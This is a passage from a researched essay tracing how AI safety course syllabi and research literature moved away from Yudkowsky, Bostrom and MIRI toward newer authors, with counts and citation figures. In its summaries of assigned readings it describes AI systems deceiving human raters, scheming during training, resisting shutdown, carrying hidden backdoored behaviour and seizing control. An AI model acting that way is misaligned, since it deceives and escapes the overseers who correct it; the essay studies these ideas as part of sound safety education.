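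The share is higher when measured by reading time. The syllabus estimates how many minutes each reading takes, and the 27 readings total a little over twelve hours. Readings by Bostrom and MIRI's staff account for three hours and ten minutes of that, or 26 percent. Much of this was Bostrom's chapter and essay, which took 45 and 60 minutes. The course used the chapter, which has the same title as his 2012 article, "The superintelligent will", to introduce instrumental convergence.

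### Had Yudkowsky already gone?

In November 2021 the core readings already included nothing by Yudkowsky, but they may have included him a few months earlier. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus, requires his essay "Optimisation and the intelligence explosion". Whoever adapted the syllabus may have added the essay, although they credited the whole list to Cambridge.

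A note in a later version makes it more likely that Cambridge once assigned Yudkowsky. The note, from late 2022, is in Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* and introduces an essay by Christiano as a response to "Yudkowsky's (2015) argument" for a sharp intelligence explosion, but that list includes no 2015 text by Yudkowsky. The note seems to be left over from a version that included both essays. If so, Ngo dropped the last required text by Yudkowsky during the course's first year.

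Even that change involved only one essay. The dates of the other readings show a larger change. Of the 27 readings on the November list, 23 had appeared since 2017. The other four are Bostrom's chapter, the Muehlhauser and Salamon extract and the two essays by Soares, so everything in the core from before 2016 came from Bostrom or MIRI. Someone designing a course in 2015 would have had little else to assign. By 2021 Ngo could fill more than five of the seven weeks without using anything by Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

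The course therefore reflected a change that had begun earlier, when other people started writing, and spread it to hundreds of readers at a time. But the syllabus also reflected the judgment of one person, Ngo, who had already decided that the early arguments fitted modern machine learning poorly. Another designer with the same literature might have kept the Sequences. The list is good evidence that alternatives existed by 2021, but weaker evidence that most researchers preferred them.

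One exchange about the November list suggests how the readings were chosen. A participant from the first round had always assumed that a superintelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue some goal, because popular introductions, including those by Yudkowsky and the blog Wait But Why, seemed to take this for granted. Reading Ngo's essay in the course had shown the participant that this was not logically necessary. The new list had moved an essay on the question from the core to the optional readings, and the participant pointed out that all the required readings for that week now assumed single-minded pursuit of a goal again. Ngo agreed and, though not entirely happy with any of the available texts, decided Carlsmith's report handled the question best and swapped it in.

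This small episode helps explain why newer essays had an advantage. The course included Carlsmith because he argued for a step that the older introductions had treated as obvious. It also kept Bostrom's chapter, since nobody had objected to its account of what an agent with large goals would do.

### What a year of new papers did to the list

By late 2022 the syllabus had grown to 34 core readings, counted the same way. Ngo kept 19 of the 27 readings from the previous November and added 15, ten of which had come out in 2022.

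The additions mostly brought the course closer to experiments. Week 2 dropped the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", which had predicted that some agents would learn the wrong goal, and added a paper by Langosco and colleagues, who had trained agents that did. Two short essays by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described how systems change as they grow. A blog post explained how OpenAI had used human feedback to make language models follow instructions. Research on the inner workings of neural networks, which had shared a week with MIRI's mathematics in 2021, now had five readings and a week of its own.

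Seven of the eight readings that Ngo removed became optional, including Carlsmith's report, Soares's "MIRI's approach" and all three readings by Hubinger. The exception was Bostrom's "The vulnerable world hypothesis", which is about dangerous technologies in general.

Repeating the earlier sum gives a familiar result. Christiano now had five readings, Ngo four, Olah three and Steinhardt two, and 20 others had one each:

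34² / (5² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 20 × 1²) = 1,156 / 74 ≈ 15.6.

That is slightly above the 14.3 of November 2021, but the list was also a quarter longer. If Christiano is credited with the readings based on papers and posts he co-wrote, he has nine and the effective number is 9.2, compared with 9.0 the year before. By either method, authorship was about as concentrated as before. The course included more new authors, but it also assigned more readings by Christiano and by Ngo himself.

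The founders' share fell. Bostrom and MIRI's staff accounted for four of the 34 readings, or 12 percent. Their share of reading time fell from 26 percent to 11 percent, or an hour and ten minutes out of about ten and a half hours. A little of this drop came from Ngo cutting his time estimate for Bostrom's chapter from 45 minutes to 25. With the old estimate, their share would be 14 percent.

Yudkowsky still had no core reading, but the first optional item in the first week on AGI was the transcript of his 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris. Ngo described it as "Probably the best standalone resource for introducing AGI risk". One likely reason it wasn't required is that it takes 110 minutes to read, and participants had about two hours for the whole week. Short extracts by several authors also give a discussion group more to disagree about than one long conversation does.

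The same list offered two short pieces by Yudkowsky on what intelligence is, along with his 2022 essay "AGI ruin", which gives his reasons for expecting catastrophe. Ngo introduced him as one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers and pointed readers to Christiano's reply. By then, a newcomer who followed the optional links would find Yudkowsky presented both as a good explainer of the basic worry and as someone with an extreme position within the field.

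### From core to optional to gone

BlueDot revised the course repeatedly after it took over. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* still credits Ngo with the original design and keeps much of his order of topics. It has two units on ways to supervise capable systems and one on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. One unit's title includes Bostrom's phrase "instrumental convergence". BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* from that year includes Soares's "Four background claims" and Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles", along with readings on the scaling of language models.

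The next version, from March 2024, had a different outline. *Template Session Plans* (2024), a facilitator guide from that June, starts with "AI and the Years Ahead" and soon moves to the training of chatbots with human or AI feedback. A later edition added a unit on making models robust and controlling those that might be working against their users. In autumn 2025, TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, was teaching a near copy of that edition.

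The table uses the rule given above and covers the four versions whose readings can be counted fully or almost fully. "Later essayists" are Christiano, Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and Ngo. Their count includes everything they wrote as first authors, including Christiano's machine learning papers. The last column is mostly work by researchers at laboratories and universities, but it also includes explanatory videos, popular articles and work from non-profits.

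| Version | Core readings | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | Other MIRI staff | Later essayists | Laboratories, universities and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 27 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Late 2022 | 34 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Autumn 2025 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 31 |
| 2026 | at least 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | at least 38 |

The 2025 row includes a first unit explaining neural networks, which was the optional week in Ngo's version. Excluding this unit would remove six readings, none by Bostrom or MIRI, and would not change the trend.

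By 2025 Bostrom's chapter had moved to the optional list, where BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* offers an extract on instrumental convergence along with the conversation between Harris and Yudkowsky. The pages by Muehlhauser and Salamon had also become optional, as BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* for the same course shows. The only required text left from the founders' circle was "Four background claims", a 15-minute essay in which Soares set out the assumptions behind MIRI's work and explained why people there thought the subject mattered.

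Along with the founders' work shown in the table, the course dropped nearly all the other 2021 readings from its core list. Of the 27 readings on the 2021 list, 19 were still core in late 2022, four in 2025 and none in 2026. The four in 2025 were Soares's essay, Olah's "Zoom In", the debate paper and the paper on iterated amplification. The course cut most heavily from the readings that had made the case for worry in the first three weeks of 2021. Of those twelve, only Soares's essay was still required in 2025. "What failure looks like", "Risks from Learned Optimization" and Ngo's own "AGI safety from first principles" had joined Bostrom's work among the optional readings.

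Of the original 27 core readings, six came from Bostrom or MIRI's staff and 21 from other people. By late 2022, four of the six and 15 of the 21 were still core (about 67 and 71 percent). By 2025, one of the six and three of the 21 were left (about 17 and 14 percent). There is no sign in these small numbers that the founders' texts were dropped faster than the rest. Each revision added new work from laboratories and universities, but none of the versions counted here added a new required text by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone at MIRI.

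This turnover first raised the later essayists' share of the core, from 26 percent in November 2021 to 29 percent in late 2022, and then cut it to 11 percent in 2025. In 2026 only one of their essays is left, Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning". Christiano, whose texts had done most to replace those of the founders, has none of the 39 core readings in his own name. His "What failure looks like" is still an optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*.

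The 2026 course, now called Technical AI Safety, gives a smaller share of its time to the reasons for concern about AI than the course Ngo taught in 2021. About half of the 2021 course examined those reasons, and the other half covered proposals for dealing with them. In 2026 one unit of six explains why building safe AI is hard. The others cover training, tests for dangerous behaviour, interpretability, ways to limit harm, and how to find work in the field. The syllabus now also includes the developers' own practice. In a lesson outlined in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, students choose one of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and spend an hour on how it tests its systems.

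Some of the general argument has moved to BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, which BlueDot now strongly recommends taking before the technical one for the wider context. Its required readings include "Introduction to AI Control", part of the essay series "Situational Awareness" and an open letter calling for an international treaty on AI. Comparing only the technical course's readings therefore understates how much general argument a newcomer reads in 2026. It probably does not exaggerate the decline of the founding texts, because the strategy readings also lean towards recent debates about companies and governments.

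Readings have also become shorter. The average core reading in November 2021 took 27 minutes by the organizers' estimate. In 2026, the average is about 12 minutes for the lessons with a stated reading time. Many of the titles are questions a beginner might search for online, such as "What is AI alignment?" or "Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?". A 45-minute philosophy chapter would fit badly into such a lesson, whatever the organizers thought of its argument. Exercises now take up part of the time that earlier participants spent reading.

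The course no longer assigns Bostrom's chapter, but it still covers his concern with self-preservation. In 2026 BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* assigns "Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?", which examines why some models resist being shut down. The title suggests two explanations, that the model is protecting itself or that its instructions were unclear. Readers of *Superintelligence* in 2014 had no such models to examine, so they could only judge whether the reasoning was sound. Students in the 2026 course learn to treat the same idea as something to test, and may never learn who first gave it its standard form.

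### How agent foundations left the course

In November 2021, one week of the course covered interpretability and agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical line of research. The course grouped the two as attempts to change how people do AI research. For agent foundations, participants read Soares's defence of the approach and "Embedded agents", which sets out the open problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. These two readings took 55 minutes, almost half of the week's total.

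The late 2022 version gave interpretability its own week and put agent foundations in the last week with governance and careers. The required reading on agent foundations shrank to the first part of "Embedded agents" and one blog post chosen from three, 25 to 30 minutes in all. The posts covered a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, a new mathematical framework for causation, and diagrams for analysing an agent's incentives. Ngo told participants that agent foundations research was less connected to existing systems than the other approaches, and that people disagreed a lot about whether it was relevant to deep learning.

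Agent foundations briefly regained space in the course in 2023. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, by Reynolds, lists about 100 minutes of material on it for week 7, more than Ngo had assigned in either earlier version. But this material was now an alternative to the default week on governance, so a participant could finish the course without reading any of it. BlueDot's outline for that year gives agent foundations a separate unit near the end. That unit was gone by June 2024, and the 2025 and 2026 versions do not have one either.

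The case for removing "Embedded agents" is fairly strong if the aim is to prepare beginners for the jobs that exist. BlueDot describes the present course as a route into safety teams at AI companies, government institutes and research fellowships, where most of the work deals with trained models. "Embedded agents" gives newcomers deep puzzles but little they could immediately try on a language model. Even in 2022, when the course still covered the subject, the project Ngo suggested in this area was a set of mathematical exercises on fixed points, while participants interested in language models could look for new failures in GPT-3.

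The drawback is that students no longer practise judging whether work on present systems will carry over to more powerful ones. They can reject MIRI's case for starting with theory, but they have to read it first. In the 2022 course, students were asked in one discussion prompt for historical cases in which a mathematical formalism had cleared up something scientists were confused about, and what they implied for agent foundations. The physics examples the prompt was meant to elicit are a decent argument for patience, but they do not show that this particular research will succeed, and beginners were poorly placed to judge that after half an hour of reading.

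A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* proposed a separate course on conceptual alignment for people who had spent years around LessWrong or had read seriously for a few months. Conceptual alignment is theoretical work on what the problem is and what a solution would need. The commenter wanted two discussions a week, one about the readings and one in which participants could try out their own ideas on each other. The commenter thought progress in this area was "less of a numbers game", so helping people who already had some background made more sense than recruiting beginners.

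BlueDot Impact partly follows that logic in a follow-on course for people who have finished the basics. The course's *Unit 1* makes Yudkowsky's "AGI ruin" a core reading and lists Christiano's rebuttal, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", directly after it, so students read the two together.

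## What do other programmes assign, and who are the later essayists?

BlueDot's readings are one organization's selection for beginners. Other people have drawn up lists for researchers, university students and the general public, and the founders are better represented on one or two of these than on BlueDot's.

The founders do best on the reading list from MATS, the training programme for junior researchers. MATS says that in the winter of 2023–24 it replaced the usual training phase with weekly discussions about strategy for most of its scholars. The organizers had noticed that earlier scholars wrote good research plans but struggled to explain how their research would help. The published list for the discussions has 39 required readings, counted the same way as those in BlueDot's course. Bostrom and Christiano wrote four each, more than anyone else.

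Only one of the four, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, is specifically about AI. Another introduces the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people could each take a risky step alone. If 100 laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. "The vulnerable world hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which may destroy civilization. The last, "Letter from Utopia", was assigned in an optional final week and describes a very good future. These three do not depend on how people build AI, so the rise of neural networks did not make them outdated.

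Yudkowsky's "AGI ruin" was optional, and the organizers recommended Christiano's reply to anyone who would read only one of the two. One required reading, a short definition of alignment, came from Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped found. Counting that entry as Yudkowsky's and two essays by Hubinger as MIRI's would raise the founders' share from 10 to 18 percent.

For the summer of 2024, the programme cut the list to five weeks and 14 core readings, because many scholars had not had time for everything. *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum v2* (Filan, 2024) includes one core text each by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. These are the same chapter of *Superintelligence* again and "The Power of Intelligence", an old Yudkowsky essay that scholars watched as a seven-minute animated video. Filan later called assigning the chapter a mistake, because people could not open it by clicking a link,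 and suggested using a forum post that summarizes it instead.

### Four lists without the founders

In May 2025, the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, a list for general readers who felt overwhelmed by the subject. It aims to cover the most influential ideas in the current debate. The 11 works all have different lead authors, none of them a founder. Nine of the works were less than a year old when the list came out.

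Harvard's first course on AI safety ran that autumn. Its teacher, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, also worked at OpenAI and declared this on the syllabus as a possible conflict of interest. Rinberg reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course, half of them experienced undergraduates. While planning it, Barak wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he wanted to cover misuse, surveillance, bias and arms races alongside loss of control, and to learn from fields such as aviation and drug safety. That plan left less room for loss of control, the founders' main concern, than a course devoted to it would have.

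Redwood Research, a non-profit, works mainly on AI control, which means preventing a system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Its 2026 *AI Futurism Reading List* is for people on a strategy fellowship and takes up to eight hours a week for four weeks. The list is openly opinionated, and its compiler picked the ideas that people at Redwood regularly use. It has about 50 recommended readings, and at least seven of the 20 on control are by Redwood researchers. The optional readings go back as far as Thomas Schelling's Cold War books on bargaining and deterrence, but include nothing by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or MIRI.

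MIT's student group, MAIA, runs an eight-week introduction in which participants do all the work during the weekly meetings. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) starts with trends in AI, then covers alignment, threats, control, interpretability, governance and careers.

The Harvard row of the table covers the readings required before three of the classes. The MIT row covers the five weeks on alignment, threats, control and governance.

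| List | Intended readers | Core readings | By Yudkowsky, Bostrom or MIRI | Most assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Junior researchers | 39 | 4 (10%) | Bostrom and Christiano, four each |
| MATS, summer 2024 | Junior researchers | 14 | 2 (14%) | Nobody has more than one |
| 80,000 Hours, May 2025 | General public | 11 | 0 | Nobody has more than one |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Graduates and experienced undergraduates | 12 | 0 | Tom Davidson and Epoch AI, two each |
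| Redwood, 2026 | Strategy fellows | About 50 | 0 | Redwood's own researchers |
| MIT, 2026 | Students | 22 | 0 | Anthropic, three |

MAIA, at MIT, still teaches the founders' ideas but puts their texts on the lower tiers of its reading list. One learning objective for its *Week 4* is to explain the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Students learn the first from a page on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site, and the second from a 2018 video by Robert Miles, who makes popular explanations of AI safety. Bostrom's 2012 article on both theses is on the second tier, along with a 2025 text by MIRI. An article by Yudkowsky on instrumental convergence is on the third.

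### Essays for some readers, code for others

Some of these programmes are meant to help people form a view about where AI is going and what to do about it. They consist mainly of discussion, and they assign essays to give the group something to argue about. Scholars at MATS had to say which steps in a story of AI takeover were most likely to fail. Redwood's fellows estimated the probability that AI systems will scheme against their makers. Ngo's follow-up to his introductory course was for people who already knew some machine learning and wanted to understand current research debates. In Ngo's outline, agent foundations is one of three tracks that participants could choose for two of the weeks.

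Other programmes prepare people for technical work. According to the directory *Self study*, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. Its participants learn mostly by writing code. *ML Safety Scholars Curriculum* points students to courses in probability, linear algebra and calculus, then assigns two weeks of machine learning from an MIT course. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, students debate the merits of recent papers, for example on whether a model that refuses a harmful request will still refuse when someone rephrases it in the past tense.

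Harvard's course was mostly of this second kind. Applicants had to reproduce a result on "emergent misalignment", the finding that language models trained to write insecure code also behave badly in unrelated ways, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The midterm was to recreate one of five papers with a small change, and many final projects did the same on a larger scale. Rinberg came to think that universities are well placed to test when published safety results fail to hold. Students who reproduce a result also learn how much it depends on details that a reader would miss.

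At the first class, a student named Valerio Pepe presented an experiment that tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. Chooi, Siwek and Wang describe it in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*. Pepe turned 50 questions about bioethics into 6,000 variants and instructed a small language model to follow four principles of bioethics when answering them. He then trained the model on its answers, without the instructions, and tested it on questions about environmental policy. Its alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4. The scores came from another copy of the same small model, so the result is only suggestive. But a student could run the experiment quickly, and neither the Sequences nor *Superintelligence* has an exercise like it.

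No core reading in the Harvard sample comes from the founders, and a programme that teaches through code has little reason to assign their work. Programmes built around discussion are more likely to include the founders, but often they don't. MATS kept a few founding texts, whereas Redwood and 80,000 Hours assigned none.

Timing may also explain the difference between MATS and the others. Both MATS lists date from 2024 or earlier, and all the lists that include no founders are later. The compilers' methods may be another reason. Ronny Fernandez, the main author of the first MATS list, tried to be fairly impartial and included much that he disagreed with, while Redwood's compiler chose the ideas that colleagues used at work. A list meant to represent a debate is more likely to include a founding text than one meant to describe how a particular team thinks.

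### The later essayists

The reading lists built around discussion still need general arguments about why and how soon AI might become dangerous. Since 2021, most of these arguments have come from a few writers who use some of the founders' ideas and replace others.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote the series "The Most Important Century" in 2021. It argues that AI able to automate science and technology could arrive within decades and speed up progress so much that people alive today may shape the whole long-run future. 80,000 Hours still recommends the series but considers some of it out of date.

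A related essay by Karnofsky, "AI could defeat all of us combined", changes an important step in Bostrom's argument. The chapter that MATS assigned from *Superintelligence* is about "cognitive superpowers", such as skill at strategy or persuasion far beyond any person's. Karnofsky argues that machines only about as able as people could be enough. A company with the computing power to train one such system could use the same computers to run copies of it, which Karnofsky estimated might number in the hundreds of millions. The copies could win by numbers and coordination. MATS put the two texts in the same week in its second edition, so scholars could ask how many of Bostrom's superpowers the danger requires.

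Ajeya Cotra worked with Karnofsky at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her guest essay in his series, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the company for themselves, but all of them behave well in the interview. *CAIAC Papers Week 2* (2025), notes from a student reading group, stresses that, in Cotra's account, a model can go wrong without any awareness.

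Cotra made the argument more specific in a 2022 report, "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". In the report's scenario, a company trains one model on many kinds of task and rewards whatever human raters score highly. The raters make mistakes, so a model that understands its situation can sometimes score better by deceiving them, and training then strengthens the habit. Once many copies of the model do most of the important work, they would score even higher by seizing control of the scoring or preventing anyone from correcting them. Cotra is applying instrumental convergence to a specific training method. Bostrom had left open how a machine would get its goals, but Cotra's conclusion depends on the method, so a company that trained its models differently would have a reason to reject it.

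Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, dealt with the founders' weakest phrase, "by default". His 2021 report on power-seeking AI splits the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the previous ones hold:

- by 2070, people can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks (65 percent);
- they have strong incentives to do so (80 percent);
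- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent);
- some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways (65 percent);
- this grows until humanity permanently loses control (40 percent);
- the loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The numbers are personal judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering the third step from 40 percent to 10, for example, reduces the total to about 1.3 percent. But the separate steps let readers say which one they doubt, which was hard to do with an argument that ran straight from a machine's goals to disaster. Carlsmith keeps Bostrom's idea that power is useful for most goals and uses it mainly to support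 the middle steps.

In a second report, "Scheming AIs" (2023), Carlsmith examined whether a system might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He put the chance at roughly 25 percent for advanced systems trained by ordinary methods. MATS made the report's summary or introduction a core reading in both editions, and Redwood has its fellows work out their own estimate from it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays, in June 2024. He extended trends in computing power and efficiency and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027, and that it would then automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence. He treated this as a matter of national security and argued that the United States should get there before its rivals, stop foreign states from stealing the models and eventually bring the work under government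 control. 80,000 Hours finds that the quantitative predictions have roughly held up, but thinks the essays may underplay the difficulty of alignment and the need for international coordination.

Aschenbrenner took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom and added a date and a budget. He asked which country would build a superintelligence, rather than whose wishes it should serve, the question that had occupied Yudkowsky in 2004. In the comments on the MATS post, a reader suggested adding Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" to the second MATS list, and was told that the list included a summary as optional reading because the full text seemed too long to ask people to read.

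"AI 2027", published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, describes a scenario with specific dates. Companies automate their own AI research, progress accelerates, and competition between the United States and China makes everyone reluctant to stop. The scenario has two endings. In one, the companies race ahead with systems that only appear to share human goals, and people lose control. In the other, the companies slow down and regain control. The first ending resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it happens inside a recognizable company with managers, deadlines and government contacts.

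Barak's students read "AI 2027" alongside an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that presents AI as a "normal technology" like electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that society adopts new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so regulation and ordinary precautions can keep up. Some students objected to "AI 2027" on the same grounds. One of the note-takers replied that the scenario needs only competition and the use of AI inside laboratories, neither of which requires public adoption. This is a good answer to the objection about speed, but it does not show that the AI systems would turn out misaligned, for which "AI 2027" relies on the older arguments.

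The scenario's dates have also changed repeatedly. By autumn 2025 its writers had moved them somewhat later, and in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which they run, moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date went from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

Heads of AI companies are now among the essayists. The 80,000 Hours list includes an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, a co-author of "Concrete Problems" who is now chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI systems. According to *Readings for week 7*, one university class in 2026 spent two sessions on his longer essay about the risks, "The Adolescence of Technology", which was the only required text that week.

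### How much do the lists agree?

If the two MATS lists are counted as one, the five programmes have roughly 130 different core texts between them. Only two of these are core in three programmes. One is "AI 2027", which Harvard, Redwood and 80,000 Hours assign. The other is "AI Control", a 2023 Redwood paper about getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. MATS assigned it in the first edition, Redwood assigns it, and MIT's MAIA assigns it in *Week 5*.

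Including optional readings, extracts and essays that 80,000 Hours names within Karnofsky's series brings the number to nine:

- in four programmes: "AI 2027" and "Situational Awareness";
- in three programmes: "AI Control" and a companion essay from Redwood, Carlsmith's "Scheming AIs", Karnofsky's "AI could defeat all of us combined", "Gradual Disempowerment", "Sleeper Agents" and "Constitutional AI".

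"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) is about a slow loss of human control like the one Christiano described in 2019. The last two papers are from Anthropic. One shows that ordinary safety training can fail to remove hidden bad behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model, and the other describes how to train a model with AI feedback based on written principles.

None of the nine texts is by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or MIRI. The founders' most assigned text is Bostrom's "The vulnerable world hypothesis", which appears in two programmes. Christiano's "What failure looks like" also appears in only two. Cotra's 2021 essay is on the 80,000 Hours and MIT lists, and AISST, a Harvard student group, assigned it in a policy fellowship. The nine texts come from several organizations, but Redwood and Anthropic produced four of them, and they are all from 2022 or later.

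The programmes assign few of the same texts, partly because their purposes differ. Someone who wants to reproduce experiments needs different reading from someone who wants to plan for a superintelligence. The programmes overlap most on recent work about scheming, control and short timelines. Two newcomers from different programmes could probably discuss "AI 2027", but neither could assume that the other had read any particular older text.

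Texts also leave the lists quickly. Of the 39 required readings on the first MATS list, five were still core about half a year later, six had become optional and 28 were gone. Most had to leave the core because it shrank to 14 texts, but nine of those 14 were new. One of Bostrom's four texts stayed in the core, as did four of the 35 by other writers. These numbers are too small to show that the organizers treated the founders differently from other writers.

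*Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), an earlier student course, shows the same turnover. It covers most of the topics in MIT's course, but only six of MIT's 22 core readings were core in it. Its week on learned goals has three core readings, including Cotra's essay. All three are optional in MAIA's *Week 3*, where the core consists of a video and experiments by Anthropic and Redwood.

The topics change more slowly. Between the spring and summer editions of 2026, MAIA added two newer subjects to its outline of the interpretability week but left its description of the week on threats, which starts with instrumental convergence, unchanged.

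Even at a moderate rate of turnover, a text from 2014 could disappear from a course without any organizer deciding that it was wrong. BlueDot's course kept about 70 percent of its core readings in the year after November 2021, which is slow turnover compared with MATS. If a course kept 70 percent every year and chose without regard to author or age, a given text would have about a 3 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of lasting ten years.

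## What do publication and citation records show?

Reading lists show what organizers want newcomers to read. Papers and their references should better show what researchers use, and there are enough of them for statistics. Unlike a course, though, the research literature can keep growing, which shrinks every earlier author's share of it.

### How fast the literature grew

The most detailed yearly figures cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. In 2026 a small team with a grant from BlueDot used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class.

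| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, and the share of their papers about safety grew about 25-fold. More than 90 percent of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Suppose all nine safety papers from 2019 had cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and 90 of the 999 from 2026 did. The book would have ten times as many citations in 2026 as in 2019, but the share of safety papers citing it would have fallen from 100 percent to 9 percent.

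The classification is rough, because the model used only titles and abstracts and, as the team concedes, the line between safety and neighbouring classes is fuzzy. Interpretability is the largest group of safety papers, with 657, but researchers may study the inner workings of a network for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The conference data also leave out workshop papers, rejected papers, laboratory reports and forum posts, which make up a large part of safety research.

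Other counts also show the literature growing, but at different rates. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds increasing growth since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning partly explains this. A separate search of preprints for safety phrases, which counts each paper once, found 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025, an elevenfold rise. The conference count rose 24-fold over the same four years. Because the total is so uncertain, a modest change in anyone's share of it means very little.

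Most of the new papers have no visible connection to the older safety community. The team that sorted the conference papers also searched their first pages and acknowledgements for a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The search will have missed some connections, but many of the people who now write safety papers probably never worked or trained in a place where colleagues expected them to know the Sequences or *Superintelligence*. They may never have come across these texts, rather than having read and rejected them.

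A subject can be prominent in what people in the field read and almost absent from the big conferences. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers are on AI control, even though Redwood's paper "AI Control" is a core reading in three of the five programmes compared earlier. Only 27 are on agent foundations, a little over 1 percent, but this is weak evidence of MIRI's decline because it shows little about how many people know MIRI's work.

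Any such share also depends on which papers count as AI safety. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

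AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Among authors with at least two of the papers studied, 83 percent of collaborations stay within one group. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Counting ethics research as part of the safety field roughly doubles the field's size, but most of the added papers had little reason to cite safety's founders.

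### The first bibliography of the field

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, or AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organizations and to give later reviews a starting point, according to *AI Safety Papers*, which describes a search tool built on the database.

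Riedel and Deibel aimed for nearly complete coverage of the formally written research that 17 organizations with an interest in safety, including MIRI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, had produced since 2016. They collected about 360 of these items. They also collected about 570 others, made up of earlier work, blog posts and work from elsewhere, but covered those areas much less completely.

The rankings cover the most cited works published in each year from 2016 to 2020. They cannot show whether newer work had overtaken the founding texts, because nearly all of those texts are older. *Superintelligence*, for example, is in the database but not in the rankings, because it came out in 2014.

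Even in that competition, the winner depends on which papers count as safety research. Riedel and Deibel warned that borderline papers, such as those on self-driving cars or on explaining neural networks, have much wider audiences and can dominate a ranking. Jacob Steinhardt, whose essays later entered the introductory course, pointed out that the 2019 ranking included AugMix, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on making image classifiers more robust. It left out another 2019 paper with Hendrycks as first author, on how well classifiers cope with corrupted images. That paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the ranking by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

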